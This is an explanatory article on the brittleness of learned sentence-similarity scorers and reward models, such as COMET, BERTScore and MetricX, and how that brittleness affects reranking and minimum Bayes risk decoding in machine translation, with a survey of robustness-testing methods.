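# Brittleness of learned sentence-similarity scorers and its effect on reranking in text generation

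## What does a semantic-difference scorer do, and how is it used to choose a text?

A semantic-difference scorer is a learned model that takes two texts and returns a number for how far apart they are in meaning. With the sign reversed, it is a similarity scorer. *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks* (Huang and Baldwin, 2023) contains the pair "Notice: I don't have an oven, just a large pot" and "Note: I don't have an oven, just a large pot", one a human translation from German and the other a machine translation. A competent reader would say that they mean the same thing, so a good scorer should put the difference between them near zero and give both about the same score against any third sentence.

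Many text generators write several versions of an output and use a scorer to choose which one the user sees. If the change from "Notice" to "Note" greatly lowers a version's score, the generator may reject a good sentence over a change that didn't affect its meaning, and output a worse sentence that happened to score higher.

### Kinds of scorer

Before learned scorers, developers compared texts by counting the sequences they shared. BLEU, for years the standard measure in machine translation, counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a reference, meaning a human translation of the same source. Another measure, chrF, counts character sequences. One flaw of counting, which Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) illustrate in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, is that replacing a word with an antonym lowers BLEU exactly as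 much as replacing it with a synonym.

Embedding similarity compares vectors instead of words. A neural network turns each word or sentence into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and texts with related meanings tend to get vectors that are close together. The scorer measures how close they are. BERTScore, the best-known example, uses vectors to match the words of one sentence to those of the other, and it needs no human ratings.

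To build a trained translation metric, developers collect translations that people have rated and train a model to predict the rating from the translation and its reference. An early example is BLEURT (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020), which was first trained on millions of artificially altered sentences and then fitted to human ratings. Later examples include COMET, XCOMET and MetricX. Some metrics learn from overall scores and others from MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), a scheme in which human raters mark and weight each translation error.

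Natural language inference (NLI) models classify whether the first sentence in a pair entails the second, contradicts it, or is neutral to it. "Green left the band in 1970" entails "Green left the band", but the reverse does not hold, so a test for equal meaning has to check entailment in both directions. NLI models can also help train other scorers. For example, Sellam and colleagues trained BLEURT to reproduce, among other signals, the three probabilities that an NLI model gave for each sentence pair.

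Quality estimation (QE) models score a translation against its source, without a reference translation. CometKiwi is the most common one in the work described below. Reward models play a similar role in training and using language models. They score a response to a prompt, and developers train them on human preferences or ratings.

Embedding scorers, reference-based translation metrics and NLI models compare two texts that might mean the same. A QE model scores a text against a source in another language. A reward model scores a text against the prompt it answers, so strictly speaking it does not measure semantic difference. Reward models are included here because generators use them in the same way, and because rewording an answer without changing its meaning should leave its reward roughly the same. The other types also overlap. COMET reads the source as well as the reference, and Kocmi,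 Avramidis and colleagues (2025) note in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that versions of MetricX and XCOMET can run with or without a reference.

### Why generate several candidates?

A translation model or language model assigns a probability to every text it could produce. *Quit While You're Ahead* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for choosing a text with a separate scorer rather than searching for the most probable one. The first is that probability under the model correlates poorly with translation quality. The second is convenience, since a developer can change what the system aims for by changing the scorer, without retraining the generator.

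So the system samples a text by drawing each next word at random according to the model's probabilities until the text ends, and it repeats this to get a pool of candidates. A scorer then ranks the pool and the system outputs the top candidate, a procedure called reranking. Its success depends on whether the pool contains a good text and whether the scorer ranks that text first. Extra samples help only with the pool.

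Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026), in *When is more search useful?*, measured how quickly the benefit of a larger pool diminishes. They sampled 1,024 translations for each source sentence and computed the quality reranking would have reached with smaller pools. With TowerPlus-2B, a small translation model, about 60% of sentences had reached at least 95% of their total gain by 128 candidates, while the rest kept improving. In half of the experiment, the same scorer, COMET-22, both selected the translation and measured its quality, using a human reference only for the measurement. The researchers warn that such gains may not carry over to other measures.

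### Two rules for choosing

The simpler rule takes the highest single score. The system scores each of N candidates on its own and outputs the winner:

$$\hat{y} = \underset{h \in C}{\arg\max}\; r(x, h)$$

Here $C$ is the set of candidates, $h$ is one of them, $x$ is the prompt or source, and $r$ is the scorer. When $C$ consists of $N$ independent samples, researchers usually call the method best-of-N, and $r$ is often a reward model. In translation, when $r$ is a QE model, they call it QE reranking.

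Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding takes the highest average similarity instead. It compares the candidates with one another and outputs the one that most resembles the rest. The idea comes from decision theory. Suppose one knew the probability $P(h' \mid x)$ that $h'$ is the true translation of $x$, and had a loss $L(h, h')$ for outputting $h$ when the truth is $h'$. The best output would then be the one with the smallest expected loss, or risk:

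$$\underset{h}{\arg\min} \sum_{h'} P(h' \mid x)\, L(h, h')$$

Nobody knows $P$, and nobody can list every possible translation. Amrhein and Sennrich set out the substitutions that make the rule usable. A sample of model outputs replaces the set of all translations as candidates. Sampled outputs also stand in for the unknown truth, each with equal weight. Finally, a similarity to maximise takes the place of the loss to minimise. The result is the formula that MBR systems compute:

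$$\hat{y}_{\text{MBR}} = \underset{h \in C}{\arg\max}\; \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} u(h, s)$$

$C$ is again the set of candidates, and $h$ is one candidate. $S$ is the set of pseudo-references, which are sampled outputs used in place of human references; $s$ is one pseudo-reference, and $|S|$ is the number of them. $u$ is the utility metric, a similarity scorer such as COMET. Usually the same outputs serve as both candidates and pseudo-references, so $C = S$.

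Suppose a German sentence says that a musician named Green left his band in 1970, and the model samples three translations. A and B differ only in that one says "quit" and the other "left", while C has the wrong year. An accurate scorer gives A and B a similarity of 1.0, because the two words mean the same here. It scores C much lower against either of them, say 0.4.

| Candidate | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Similarity to C | Average |
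|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Green left the band in 1970." | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| B: "Green quit the band in 1970." | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| C: "Green left the band in 1980." | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

A and B tie, and the system can output either without harm. Counting the words that differ would not have separated the good change from the bad one, since B and C each differ from A by one word.

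MBR can also choose the wrong text even when the scorer is accurate, because it amounts to a vote among the samples. In the example, if the model had written "1980" twice and "1970" once, the same accurate scorer would have given the two wrong translations 0.8 and the right one 0.6. An accurate QE model would still have chosen correctly, because it scores each candidate against the source. MBR also needs more computation. With 128 candidates, QE reranking needs 128 scores and MBR needs 128 × 128, or 16,384.

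### Overpenalisation and insensitivity

Both rules assume that the scorer is right. It can be wrong by reacting too much to an edit, or by reacting too little.

Overpenalisation means that a scorer lowers its score for an edit by more than human judges do. Huang and Baldwin's oven sentence is an example. They normalised the scores so that an average translation gets 0 and one standard deviation counts as 1. The COMET model they tested gave the "Note" version of the sentence 2.08, a very good score. They then changed "pot" to "casserole", and the score fell by 2.44 to −0.36. Human raters, asked how well each version kept the meaning of the reference, lowered their normalised rating by 0.95. Some drop is right because a casserole is not quite a pot, so only the excess of about 1.5 counts as overpenalisation. The example is extreme by design, since Huang and Baldwin used a search program to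 look for small edits that would lower the score by more than one standard deviation.

Insensitivity is the reverse, where a scorer barely changes its score although the meaning has changed. The sentence about Green and his band is a real example. Amrhein and Sennrich sampled 100 translations per source sentence and ran MBR on them with different utility metrics. With a version of chrF, the system chose a translation with the correct year, 1970. With COMET, it chose "Three years after the creation, Green left the band in 1980". They saw several such cases, in which most of the samples had the correct number or name, but it had too little weight in COMET's score to decide the choice.

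That was a COMET model from 2020 or 2021, and newer scorers do better but still have the problem. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, kept each translation fixed and replaced a name in the reference with a wrong one, such as Pablo Picasso for the painter Vicente Siso. The translation's score should then have gone down, but XCOMET-XXL and MetricX-24-XXL, the two most robust scorers in their comparison, raised it in roughly a quarter of cases.

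COMET models appear in both the casserole example and the 1980 example, so the same family of scorers can penalize some differences too heavily and others too lightly. Making the scorers less sensitive to all differences would not help, because it would reduce the penalty for wrong years as well as the penalty in the casserole example.

### Where reranking is in use

Reranking is used most visibly in machine translation. WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, runs a competition for systems from research groups and companies. According to Chen and colleagues, nearly all the top systems in its recent general translation tasks used reranking, either when producing the output or when building training data. When Kocmi and colleagues published the automatic ranking for 2025, they warned that it might favour systems that rerank with QE or MBR, and that a human evaluation would replace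 it. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, call this problem metric bias, the part of a score gain that comes from selecting for the scorer and not from better text. The organisers had added a large language model as a judge to reduce the bias, but found that some participants had already used the same judge as a reward model.

*UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) shows one way the practice is changing. It describes a system for 23 translation directions in which a language model translates each document eight times, each time with the instruction to improve on its last attempt. The language model Gemini 3.5 Flash then compares the attempts in pairs, in both orders, and the system passes on the attempt with the best record of wins.

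They chose pairwise comparison over QE reranking after testing both on human-rated translations from the previous year's competition, with eight translations per source text. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the human ranking and 0 is none, the best QE model, CometKiwi-23-XXL, scored 5.2 for English to Chinese and 8.6 for English to Russian. The Gemini judge scored 22.4 and 30.6, which is clearly better but still weak agreement. For Chinese, it ranked the best translation first in about 20% of cases, while random guessing would give 12.5%. The candidates came from as many as 18 systems, including some of the strongest of that year, so the test does not show whether eight attempts by one model would be easier or harder to tell apart.

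Outside translation, *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) takes the same rule to the transcription of speech.

Older scorers are still in use. In their 2026 experiments, Chen and colleagues and Garcia Gilabert and colleagues both reranked with COMET-22 and CometKiwi-22, models from 2022. Chen and colleagues say that larger scorers such as MetricX would have taken too much compute with up to 512 candidates per sentence. The faults that researchers found in scorers of that generation are therefore still relevant to pipelines that people build now, although they no longer show how well the best available scorers perform.

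## How do the scorers compute a difference, and where can a small edit change it?

A spelling change can show how the main scorers work. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan et al., 2025) gives the example of a Czech sentence whose reference translation is "It was like having felt a draught from a grave". Another translation has "draft" in place of "draught". These are the American and British spellings of the same word, so the meaning is the same.

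### Tokens and vectors

All the scorers first use a tokenizer to split the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The tokenizer of BERT, the language model inside BERTScore and BLEURT, splits words outside its vocabulary into common sequences of characters. "Draught" and "draft" become different tokens, and the rarer spelling may be split into two tokens while the other remains one.

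Edits that a reader can't see can also change a score. The forum post *BPE tokenizers and spaces before words* explains that the tokenizers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, two other language models, treat the space before a word as part of its token. The first word of a text has no space before it, so it can get a different token from the same word later on. PyPI's *BERTScore* page, which documents the standard BERTScore software, advises users to delete repeated spaces because RoBERTa's tokenizer turns them into extra tokens. It also warns that a faster version of the tokenizer gives different scores, so a score can change without any edit to the text.

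Next, a neural network called an encoder turns each token into a vector. Each vector depends on the whole sentence, so "draught" gets a different vector in "a draught of air" than in "draught beer". Replacing one word therefore also changes the vectors of the words around it.

Encoders learn these vectors from tasks such as predicting hidden words. That task does not require two spellings of a word to have the same vector, and it may even favour different vectors, since one British spelling makes other British spellings in the same text more likely.

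### BERTScore: matching word by word

BERTScore compares every token of one text with every token of the other. The measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Let $\mathbf{a}_1, \dots, \mathbf{a}_m$ be the vectors of the reference and $\mathbf{b}_1, \dots, \mathbf{b}_n$ those of the candidate, all scaled to length 1, so that the cosine is simply the product $\mathbf{a}_i^\top \mathbf{b}_j$. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, define three scores:

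$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{j}\, \mathbf{a}_i^\top \mathbf{b}_j \qquad P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_{i}\, \mathbf{a}_i^\top \mathbf{b}_j \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Recall, $R$, is the average similarity between each reference token and its closest candidate token. Precision, $P$, is the average similarity between each candidate token and its closest reference token, and $F_1$ combines the two. The matching is greedy, meaning that each token is matched to the most similar one even if another token has already been matched to it.

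If each word is one token, the sentence about the grave has 11 tokens, including the full stop. An exact copy scores 1. Suppose that "draft" and "draught" have a similarity of 0.80, and that the changed context lowers the similarity of each of the other ten tokens to its counterpart from 1 to 0.98. Recall is then (10 × 0.98 + 0.80) / 11, or about 0.964. In this invented example, half of the loss comes from the ten unchanged tokens.

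Deleting a comma affects BERTScore differently from moving one. If a comma is deleted from the candidate, the comma in the reference has to match some other token, and recall falls. If the comma only moves, the two commas can still match each other, because the formula ignores position. The score then changes only because each token's vector depends on its context. This makes BERTScore tolerant of harmless moves, but also leaves it little information for detecting moves that change the meaning.

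Two optional settings change the size of the penalty. One gives more weight to words that appear in fewer of the test set's reference sentences. If "draught" had four times the weight of the other tokens, recall in the example would fall to about 0.929. With this setting, the penalty for an edit depends partly on the other reference sentences in the test set.

The other setting stretches the scale. Raw scores tend to fall in a narrow range, so Zhang and colleagues computed the average score $b$ of randomly paired sentences and replaced $R$ with $(R-b)/(1-b)$. In the sample output on the PyPI page, an $F_1$ of 0.959 becomes 0.759, which makes the gap to a perfect score about six times as large. Rescaling keeps the candidates in the same order, so it doesn't affect reranking, but the size of a drop is hard to interpret without knowing the scale.

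### Cosine similarity: one vector per sentence

Sentence-embedding scorers condense each text into a single vector before they compare anything. The usual method, mean pooling, averages the token vectors $\mathbf{x}_1, \dots, \mathbf{x}_n$. The score is the cosine of the two averages:

$$\boldsymbol{\mu}_X = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{x}_i \qquad \text{sim}(X, Y) = \frac{\boldsymbol{\mu}_X \cdot \boldsymbol{\mu}_Y}{\lVert\boldsymbol{\mu}_X\rVert\,\lVert\boldsymbol{\mu}_Y\rVert}$$

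Some scorers use the vector of a special marker at the beginning or end of the text instead of the average.

Averages of ordinary BERT vectors are a poor measure of sentence similarity. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) compared them with human similarity ratings on seven test sets and found an average rank correlation of 0.55, lower than the 0.61 for averages of GloVe vectors, an older kind that ignores context. Training BERT further on about a million sentence pairs from NLI datasets raised the correlation to 0.75.

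Mean pooling dilutes an edit because, in a text of $n$ tokens, changing one token vector moves the average by only $1/n$ of that change, plus any effect of the new context on the other vectors. In *Distance-to-Distance Ratio*, Qureshi, Rice and Wolpert (2026) took 500 excerpts of about 46 words each from two books and made two copies of each, replacing a word with a synonym in one and with a random word in the other. With mean pooling, the two copies got almost the same similarity to the original. The preprint promotes a rival measure, and some of its synonyms are poor ("right relations" for "good relations"), which makes the two groups harder to separate. Still, the result suggests that in longer texts pooling is more likely to hide a real change than to exaggerate a harmless one.

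Two candidates' cosine distances from the reference (1 minus the cosine) can also differ by more than the cosine distance between the candidates. Ordinary distances don't allow this. If two towns are 10 km apart, their distances to a third town can differ by at most 10 km. But suppose candidate A's vector is 30 degrees from the reference's and candidate B's is 30 degrees further in the same direction. The cosine distance between A and B is 0.13, while their distances from the reference are 0.13 and 0.50, a difference of 0.37.

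Two paraphrases can therefore look nearly identical and still score quite differently against the reference. Huang and Baldwin found such inconsistencies in BERTScore, which is built from cosines. In one case, adding "good" before "Latin American ingredients" lowered a translation's score against the reference by more than it lowered its similarity to the unedited version. The geometry could explain such cases, but Huang and Baldwin did not test for a cause.

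### BLEURT and COMET: predicting a human rating

BLEURT reads the reference and the candidate together, as one sequence, so the encoder can compare them directly. A special marker stands at the front of the sequence, and its vector $\mathbf{v}$ serves as a summary of the pair. A final layer with weights $W$ and a constant $b$ turns that vector into a predicted rating, and training reduces the squared difference from the human rating $y_i$ over $N$ examples:

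$$\hat{y} = W\mathbf{v} + b \qquad \text{loss} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2$$

COMET encodes each text separately. As Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, describe it, the model mixes the vectors from the encoder's different layers, using weights that it learns, and then averages over the tokens. This gives one vector each for the source, $\mathbf{s}$, the translation, $\mathbf{h}$, and the reference, $\mathbf{r}$. COMET joins them into a longer vector:

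$$\mathbf{z} = [\,\mathbf{h};\ \mathbf{r};\ \mathbf{h}\odot\mathbf{s};\ \mathbf{h}\odot\mathbf{r};\ |\mathbf{h}-\mathbf{s}|;\ |\mathbf{h}-\mathbf{r}|\,]$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry, and the bars mean taking the absolute value of each entry. A small neural network $g$ turns $\mathbf{z}$ into a predicted rating, and training again minimises the squared error. *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (2020) describes a competition version that follows the same steps with a larger encoder and a larger $g$.

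Separate encoding saves computation in MBR. Amrhein and Sennrich encoded each candidate once and reused its vector in every comparison. With 128 candidates, the large encoder processes 128 candidates and one source, and only the small network runs 16,384 times.

When "draft" replaces "draught", the tokens change, then their vectors, and then the average $\mathbf{h}$, probably by a small amount. Five of the six parts of $\mathbf{z}$ contain $\mathbf{h}$, so they all change as well. For a small shift $\Delta\mathbf{h}$, the change in the score is roughly

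$$\Delta\hat{y} \approx \nabla_{\mathbf{h}}\, g \cdot \Delta\mathbf{h}$$

where $\nabla_{\mathbf{h}}\, g$ is the slope of the network's output as $\mathbf{h}$ changes. Training pushes the score towards the human rating at each rated translation, but it sets no direct limit on how steep the slope is around it. Where the network is steep, a tiny shift can cause a large drop. Where it is flat, a wrong year can pass almost unnoticed.

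This could explain why COMET models make both kinds of error, but it doesn't establish what happened in any particular case. Huang and Baldwin's search program had access only to final scores, so we can't tell from the casserole example whether the encoder or the final network caused the drop.

BERTScore (before any rescaling) and cosine similarity give an exact copy of any sentence a score of 1. In COMET, an exact copy makes $|\mathbf{h}-\mathbf{r}|$ zero, but the network also takes $\mathbf{h}$ and $\mathbf{r}$ as inputs. Exact copies of two different references can therefore get different scores, so COMET's score is not a true distance.

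### NLI in both directions

An NLI model reads a pair of sentences and produces three numbers, $z_E$, $z_N$ and $z_C$, for entailment, neutral and contradiction. A standard formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities that sum to 1. For entailment it gives

$$P_E(a \to b) = \frac{e^{z_E}}{e^{z_E}+e^{z_N}+e^{z_C}}$$

To test whether two sentences mean the same, one runs the model in both orders and keeps the weaker result:

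$$q(a,b) = \min\{\,P_E(a \to b),\ P_E(b \to a)\,\}$$

A system can use $q$ as a score or accept the pair when $q$ exceeds a threshold such as 0.5.

A threshold can turn a very small change in score into a different decision. Suppose a test accepts a pair only if the model scores entailment above 0.5 in both directions. If the model gives 0.95 for "draught" entailing "draft" but only 0.48 for the reverse, perhaps because "draft" more often means an unfinished document, the test rejects the pair. Raising the 0.48 to 0.52 would change that decision, while lowering the 0.95 to 0.55 would not affect it.

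Requiring entailment in both directions also makes the test reject more true paraphrases, since an error in either direction causes a rejection. If the model detects entailment in each direction for 95% of true paraphrases and its errors are independent, the test accepts only about 90% of them.

### Why training doesn't remove the problem

The formulas do not guarantee that paraphrases get similar scores, so the scorers would have to learn this from training. The losses for BLEURT and COMET's rating models compare one prediction with one human rating at a time, so a paraphrase of a rated translation affects the loss only if it is also in the data with its own rating. Neither loss contains a term such as $(f(h,r) - f(h',r))^2$, which would directly penalise the difference between the scores that the scorer $f$ gives a translation $h$ and its paraphrase $h'$ against the same reference $r$.

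Rei and colleagues also trained a version of COMET on pairs of translations, one better and one worse. It learns to put the better one closer to the source and the reference than the worse one, by a fixed margin. The competition data used to train it leave out pairs whose ratings differ by 25 points or less on a 100-point scale, which excludes pairs of equally good wordings of the same sentence.

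In one set-up, Reimers and Gurevych came closer to what is needed by training the cosine between two sentence vectors to match a human rating of the sentences' similarity. This pulls the vectors of paraphrases together. The main dataset they used for this has 5,749 training pairs, taken from captions, news and forums, so it must leave out many kinds of edit.

Human ratings of translations are also scarce. Sellam and colleagues had 5,360 for their experiments on the 2017 competition, and the COMET model that predicts MQM scores was trained on 12,000 translated customer-support messages. Many ratings are noisy too. According to Juraska and colleagues, the 0-to-100 ratings that make up much of the available data came mostly from non-experts, and they left out one batch from 2021 because of its low quality. If raters disagree by many points about the same sentence, a model can't learn from their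 scores that a spelling change shouldn't lower the score.

The ratings also cover more than meaning. An MQM rater can mark a punctuation error in a translation whose meaning is clear, and MetricX's training data include artificial examples of bad translations with missing punctuation. A metric trained to predict such ratings should slightly penalize a missing full stop.

#### Artificial sentences as an early remedy

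Sellam and colleagues tried to make up for the shortage of ratings by training BLEURT on many more kinds of difference. They took 1.8 million passages from Wikipedia and made about 6.5 million altered versions. In some, they hid up to 15 words and used BERT to fill the gaps, which changes the wording but keeps the sentence fluent. They translated others into another language and back, mainly to get paraphrases, though the translation models' mistakes were useful too. They also deleted random words from about 30% of the altered versions to imitate broken output.

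These pairs had no human ratings, so BLEURT learned to predict nine automatic signals for each one, including its BLEU score, its BERTScore values and the probability that one sentence was a back-translation of the other. On the 2017 data, adding this stage before training on human ratings raised the average rank correlation with those ratings from 59.8 to 62.5 out of 100.

Training on BERTScore, entailment and the back-translation probabilities helped the model, while training on BLEU and ROUGE, another measure that counts shared words, made it worse. Sellam and colleagues suggest that signals which agree poorly with human judgement can do harm. Paraphrases give a further reason to expect this, because BLEU falls when the wording changes, so a model that learns to predict BLEU learns to react to wording. The artificial data included many paraphrases, but several of the training targets still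 scored them as different.

#### Which explanations have been tested?

Sellam and colleagues tested whether old, weak translations make poor training data. They trained BLEURT on low-rated translations and tested it on high-rated ones, widening the mismatch in steps. Without the artificial data, BLEURT's agreement with human ratings soon fell below BERTScore's and then below BLEU's. With the artificial data, this happened only at the largest mismatch.

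That supports the explanation, with two reservations. The training set shrank as the mismatch grew, to 11.9% of its original size at the extreme, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of too little data from that of the wrong data. It also measured agreement with ratings, not whether paraphrases receive similar scores.

Huang and Baldwin found that BLEURT and COMET did worst on altered versions of translations from 2022, the best translations in their study. They too attribute this to training on ratings from earlier years, which they call the likely cause. But BERTScore, which doesn't train on human ratings, also did badly on the 2022 sentences, so old ratings can't be the whole explanation.

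Amrhein and Sennrich suspected two causes specific to sampling and MBR. Sampled translations contain errors that were rarer in the translations COMET learned from, and pseudo-references are machine translations, whereas COMET expects human ones. Retraining on artificial errors helped only partly, so a lack of such examples may not be the only cause here either.

Another conjecture concerns the shape of the vector space. In *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, Tran and Rossetto (2025) studied CLIP, a model that gives texts and images comparable vectors so that a text can be used to search for images. They altered 190 search queries and measured how far each query's vector moved and how much the ranking of about a million video frames changed. Paraphrases and synonyms changed the rankings a great deal, but changes to punctuation and case had the largest effect on the rankings relative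 to how far they moved the vector.

Tran and Rossetto point to earlier findings that CLIP's vectors lie close together in a thin shell, where a slight shift may be enough to change the result, but they did not test that explanation. Their measure also divides by how far the vector moves, so very small movements tend to produce high values. A set of a million images includes far more close neighbours that can swap places than a pool of 128 translations does. The experiment is only an analogy for text scorers, but it shows that a ranking can change even when a vector barely moves.

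### What is different in newer scorers?

COMET's basic design is still in use. *Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Translation Assessment of Indian Languages* (2025) describes a metric with the same separate encoding, pooling and squared-error training.

MetricX-25 has a much larger encoder, made from the 12-billion-parameter language model Gemma 3. It reads the source, the translation and, if there is one, the reference together, averages the token vectors, and passes the average to an output layer that predicts a rating. On 2024 test data, its choices between two translations matched human ratings more often than its predecessor's did. For Japanese to Chinese, agreement rose from 53.9% to 57.7%. These tests used ordinary translations, so they don't show whether the metric is steadier under small edits. Its training ratings date from 2015 to 2023, so the gap between old training data and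 newer translations remains.

MetricX-25's input now names the language variety, which in the spelling example is "English (United Kingdom)". A British rater could fairly mark "draft" as a spelling mistake, while an American rater would not. MetricX-25 can learn this difference from the label, but a metric whose input doesn't specify the variety has no reliable basis for choosing between the two judgments.

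Other scorers look for individual errors. XCOMET labels the stretches of a translation that contain mistakes. GemSpanEval, which Juraska and colleagues built from a larger Gemma model, lists errors with a category and severity for each. Developers can see which errors the model found, but a score computed from the list can jump after a small edit. MQM generally counts a minor error as 1 point and a major one as 5, so if the edit changes the model's label for the same error from minor to major, the score gets worse by 4 points.

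A reward model is usually a language model with an output layer that gives a single number. Training typically uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and teaches the model to score the preferred one higher. The two answers normally differ in quality, so this training also does little to make the model score an answer and its paraphrase alike.

A general language model acting as a judge, such as the Gemini model that Wu and colleagues used to compare translations in pairs, reads the candidates and generates a verdict without needing an output layer fitted to ratings. It still converts the text into tokens and contextual vectors first, so a change of spelling can alter everything that follows. When the judge finds two candidates almost equal, a slight change in the probabilities may reverse the verdict, as it can when an NLI test is near its threshold.

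## How can a test tell a scoring error from a real change of meaning?

Showing that a scorer overreacts to harmless edits requires edits that really are harmless. Any reader can confirm that swapping "draught" and "draft" is harmless, but a large test needs thousands of edits, usually made by software. The software often checks each edit with a similarity model and keeps it if the vectors of the two versions are close enough. That model is the same kind as the scorer being tested, since both are meant to measure similarity of meaning.

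Huang and Baldwin describe an ambiguity that arises when the check approves an edit as preserving meaning, but the score then falls sharply. The scorer may be wrong, because the meaning hasn't changed. Or the check may have approved an edit that did change the meaning, in which case the lower score is correct. The score alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

Similarity checks can miss a change of meaning. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) shows a pair of sentences that have close sentence vectors but that an NLI model correctly labels as a contradiction. The paper's search for texts that fool similarity models found some, though fewer than such searches find for other language models. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that many edited texts used in robustness tests did not keep their meaning, and that the sentence encoders that approved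 them had particular trouble with antonyms.

A faulty check can also hide a scoring error. If an edit introduces a wrong year and neither the check nor the scorer detects it, the check labels the edit harmless, the score stays steady, and the tester wrongly concludes that the scorer is robust.

Researchers can try to tell a scoring error from a real change of meaning in four ways. They can ask people to judge the meaning, look for contradictions among the scorer's own scores, use edits whose effect on meaning they know in advance, or make the same edit to two texts and test only whether the scorer ranks them in a different order.

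### Asking people

Huang and Baldwin dropped the similarity check and required only that the edited translation stay about as fluent as before. People then rated both versions, as in the casserole example, so the edits didn't have to preserve the meaning.

The raters saw the reference and both translations side by side, in random order, with the changed words highlighted. They used a slider to mark how much of the reference's meaning each translation expressed. Huang and Baldwin expected this layout to make raters exaggerate the difference, which would make overpenalisation harder to find. To catch careless work, they put 30 control items in each batch of 100. Half repeated earlier items, and half were versions with four random words missing. They rejected a batch unless the rater's scores clearly separated the damaged items from the repeated ones. About a third of the batches failed, although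 the raters had been trained.

The wording of the question matters too. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) argues against asking whether two texts are "similar", since people may say yes when only a few words differ, even if those words reverse the meaning. It proposes asking raters to score, from 1 to 5, how well the changes preserve the meaning, and accepting an edit if its average rating reaches a set threshold. Michel, Li and colleagues, in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, use a six-level scale whose top two levels both mean "essentially equal". The lower one is for sentences with unnatural expressions, so a rater can mark a typo without calling it a change of meaning.

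Even careful raters disagree about whether an edit preserves meaning. In *Perceptual Models of Machine-Edited Text*, Merkhofer, Mendoza and colleagues (2021) showed native English speakers two machine-edited versions of a sentence and asked which better preserved its meaning. Two raters agreed 82% of the time on sentences from scientific abstracts and 87% on Reddit posts, where guessing would give 50%. Many of these choices were easy because some of the editing programs garbled their sentences badly, so agreement on whether "casserole" keeps the meaning of "pot" could well be lower.

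Human ratings are also expensive, so researchers look for a substitute that doesn't share the faults of a learned scorer. Character-based measures do surprisingly well. In Merkhofer and colleagues' data, chrF agreed with the raters' choice 84% of the time, edit distance (the number of characters that must be changed) 83%, and BLEURT 77%. Michel and colleagues also found that chrF matched human ratings of edited sentences more closely than BLEU did. But many of the edits in both studies were misspellings or bad rewrites, where the number of changed characters is a fair guide to the damage. Changing "1970" to "1980" alters only one character, so it would barely lower a character-based score even though it changes the meaning.

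### Self-consistency

If a scorer gives two texts almost the highest possible similarity, it should also give them about the same score against any third text. Huang and Baldwin used this to test BERTScore without human ratings. Let $s$ be the score in standard deviations, $o$ the original translation, $e$ the edited one and $r$ the reference. They counted a failure when both of these held:

$$s(o,o) - s(e,o) < 0.3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad s(o,r) - s(e,r) > 0.4$$

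In the "Latin American ingredients" example, adding "good" lowered the similarity to the original by 0.27 and the score against the reference by 0.40. The test compares the scorer's outputs only with each other, so it doesn't matter whether "good" changes the meaning. The two drops differ by 0.13 standard deviations, which shows how small a failure can be.

Passing the test proves little, because a scorer can be consistent and still be wrong. A scorer that gives every pair of texts the same score would pass. So would one that treats "pot" and "casserole" as far apart and lowers the score to match, or one that treats "1970" and "1980" as the same and gives both sentences the same score.

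The test also needs a scorer that can compare any two texts in either order. BLEURT takes a candidate and a reference, and swapping them changes the score. Huang and Baldwin averaged the scores from the two orders and found no failures among 1,000 translations. They did not take this as evidence that BLEURT is consistent, because its scores were so low when the edited translation served as the reference that few pairs counted as close. The test doesn't apply directly to reward models either, because they don't compare two responses with each other.

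### Edits with a known effect

Some edits preserve meaning by construction. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) alters the items of an existing test set for reward models in 28 ways. For answers that contain Python code, one edit renames the variables and removes unnecessary spaces. The program still does the same thing, so no similarity model is needed to confirm that the meaning is unchanged. In the test set's mathematics items, the better solution happened always to have its final answer in a box, and the worse one always had it under a heading. Another edit swaps the two formats, which doesn't change whether either answer is correct.

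Rules cover only a narrow range of edits. To get more natural ones, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the texts, or translated them into Spanish and back. They accepted a back-translation only if its sentence vector had a cosine of at least 0.7 with the original's, which makes the test circular again because it relies on the kind of learned similarity score it is meant to check. They acknowledge that they made only small manual checks and cannot strictly guarantee equal meaning.

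Knowing how an edit affects meaning also doesn't tell us how it affects quality. One of their edits puts ten quotation marks on each side of a response. The meaning stays the same, but the response looks worse, so a reward model could reasonably lower its score.

#### How perturber checks its edits

*perturber* (Tran, 2026) presents an IBM tool meant to measure whether such edits preserve meaning. The tool offers 68 edits in 11 families, including typos, extra spaces, curly quotation marks and paraphrases. It applies one edit at a time, and for the rule-based edits the same settings always produce the same text, so two research groups can be sure they tested the same change.

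Tran used a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, to judge whether the original and edited texts in 313 pairs meant the same. A judge could score well by approving pairs that had hardly changed, so he also measured edit distance to confirm that the wording had changed. He considered embedding similarity as the second measure, but it correlated with the judge's verdicts and would have added little.

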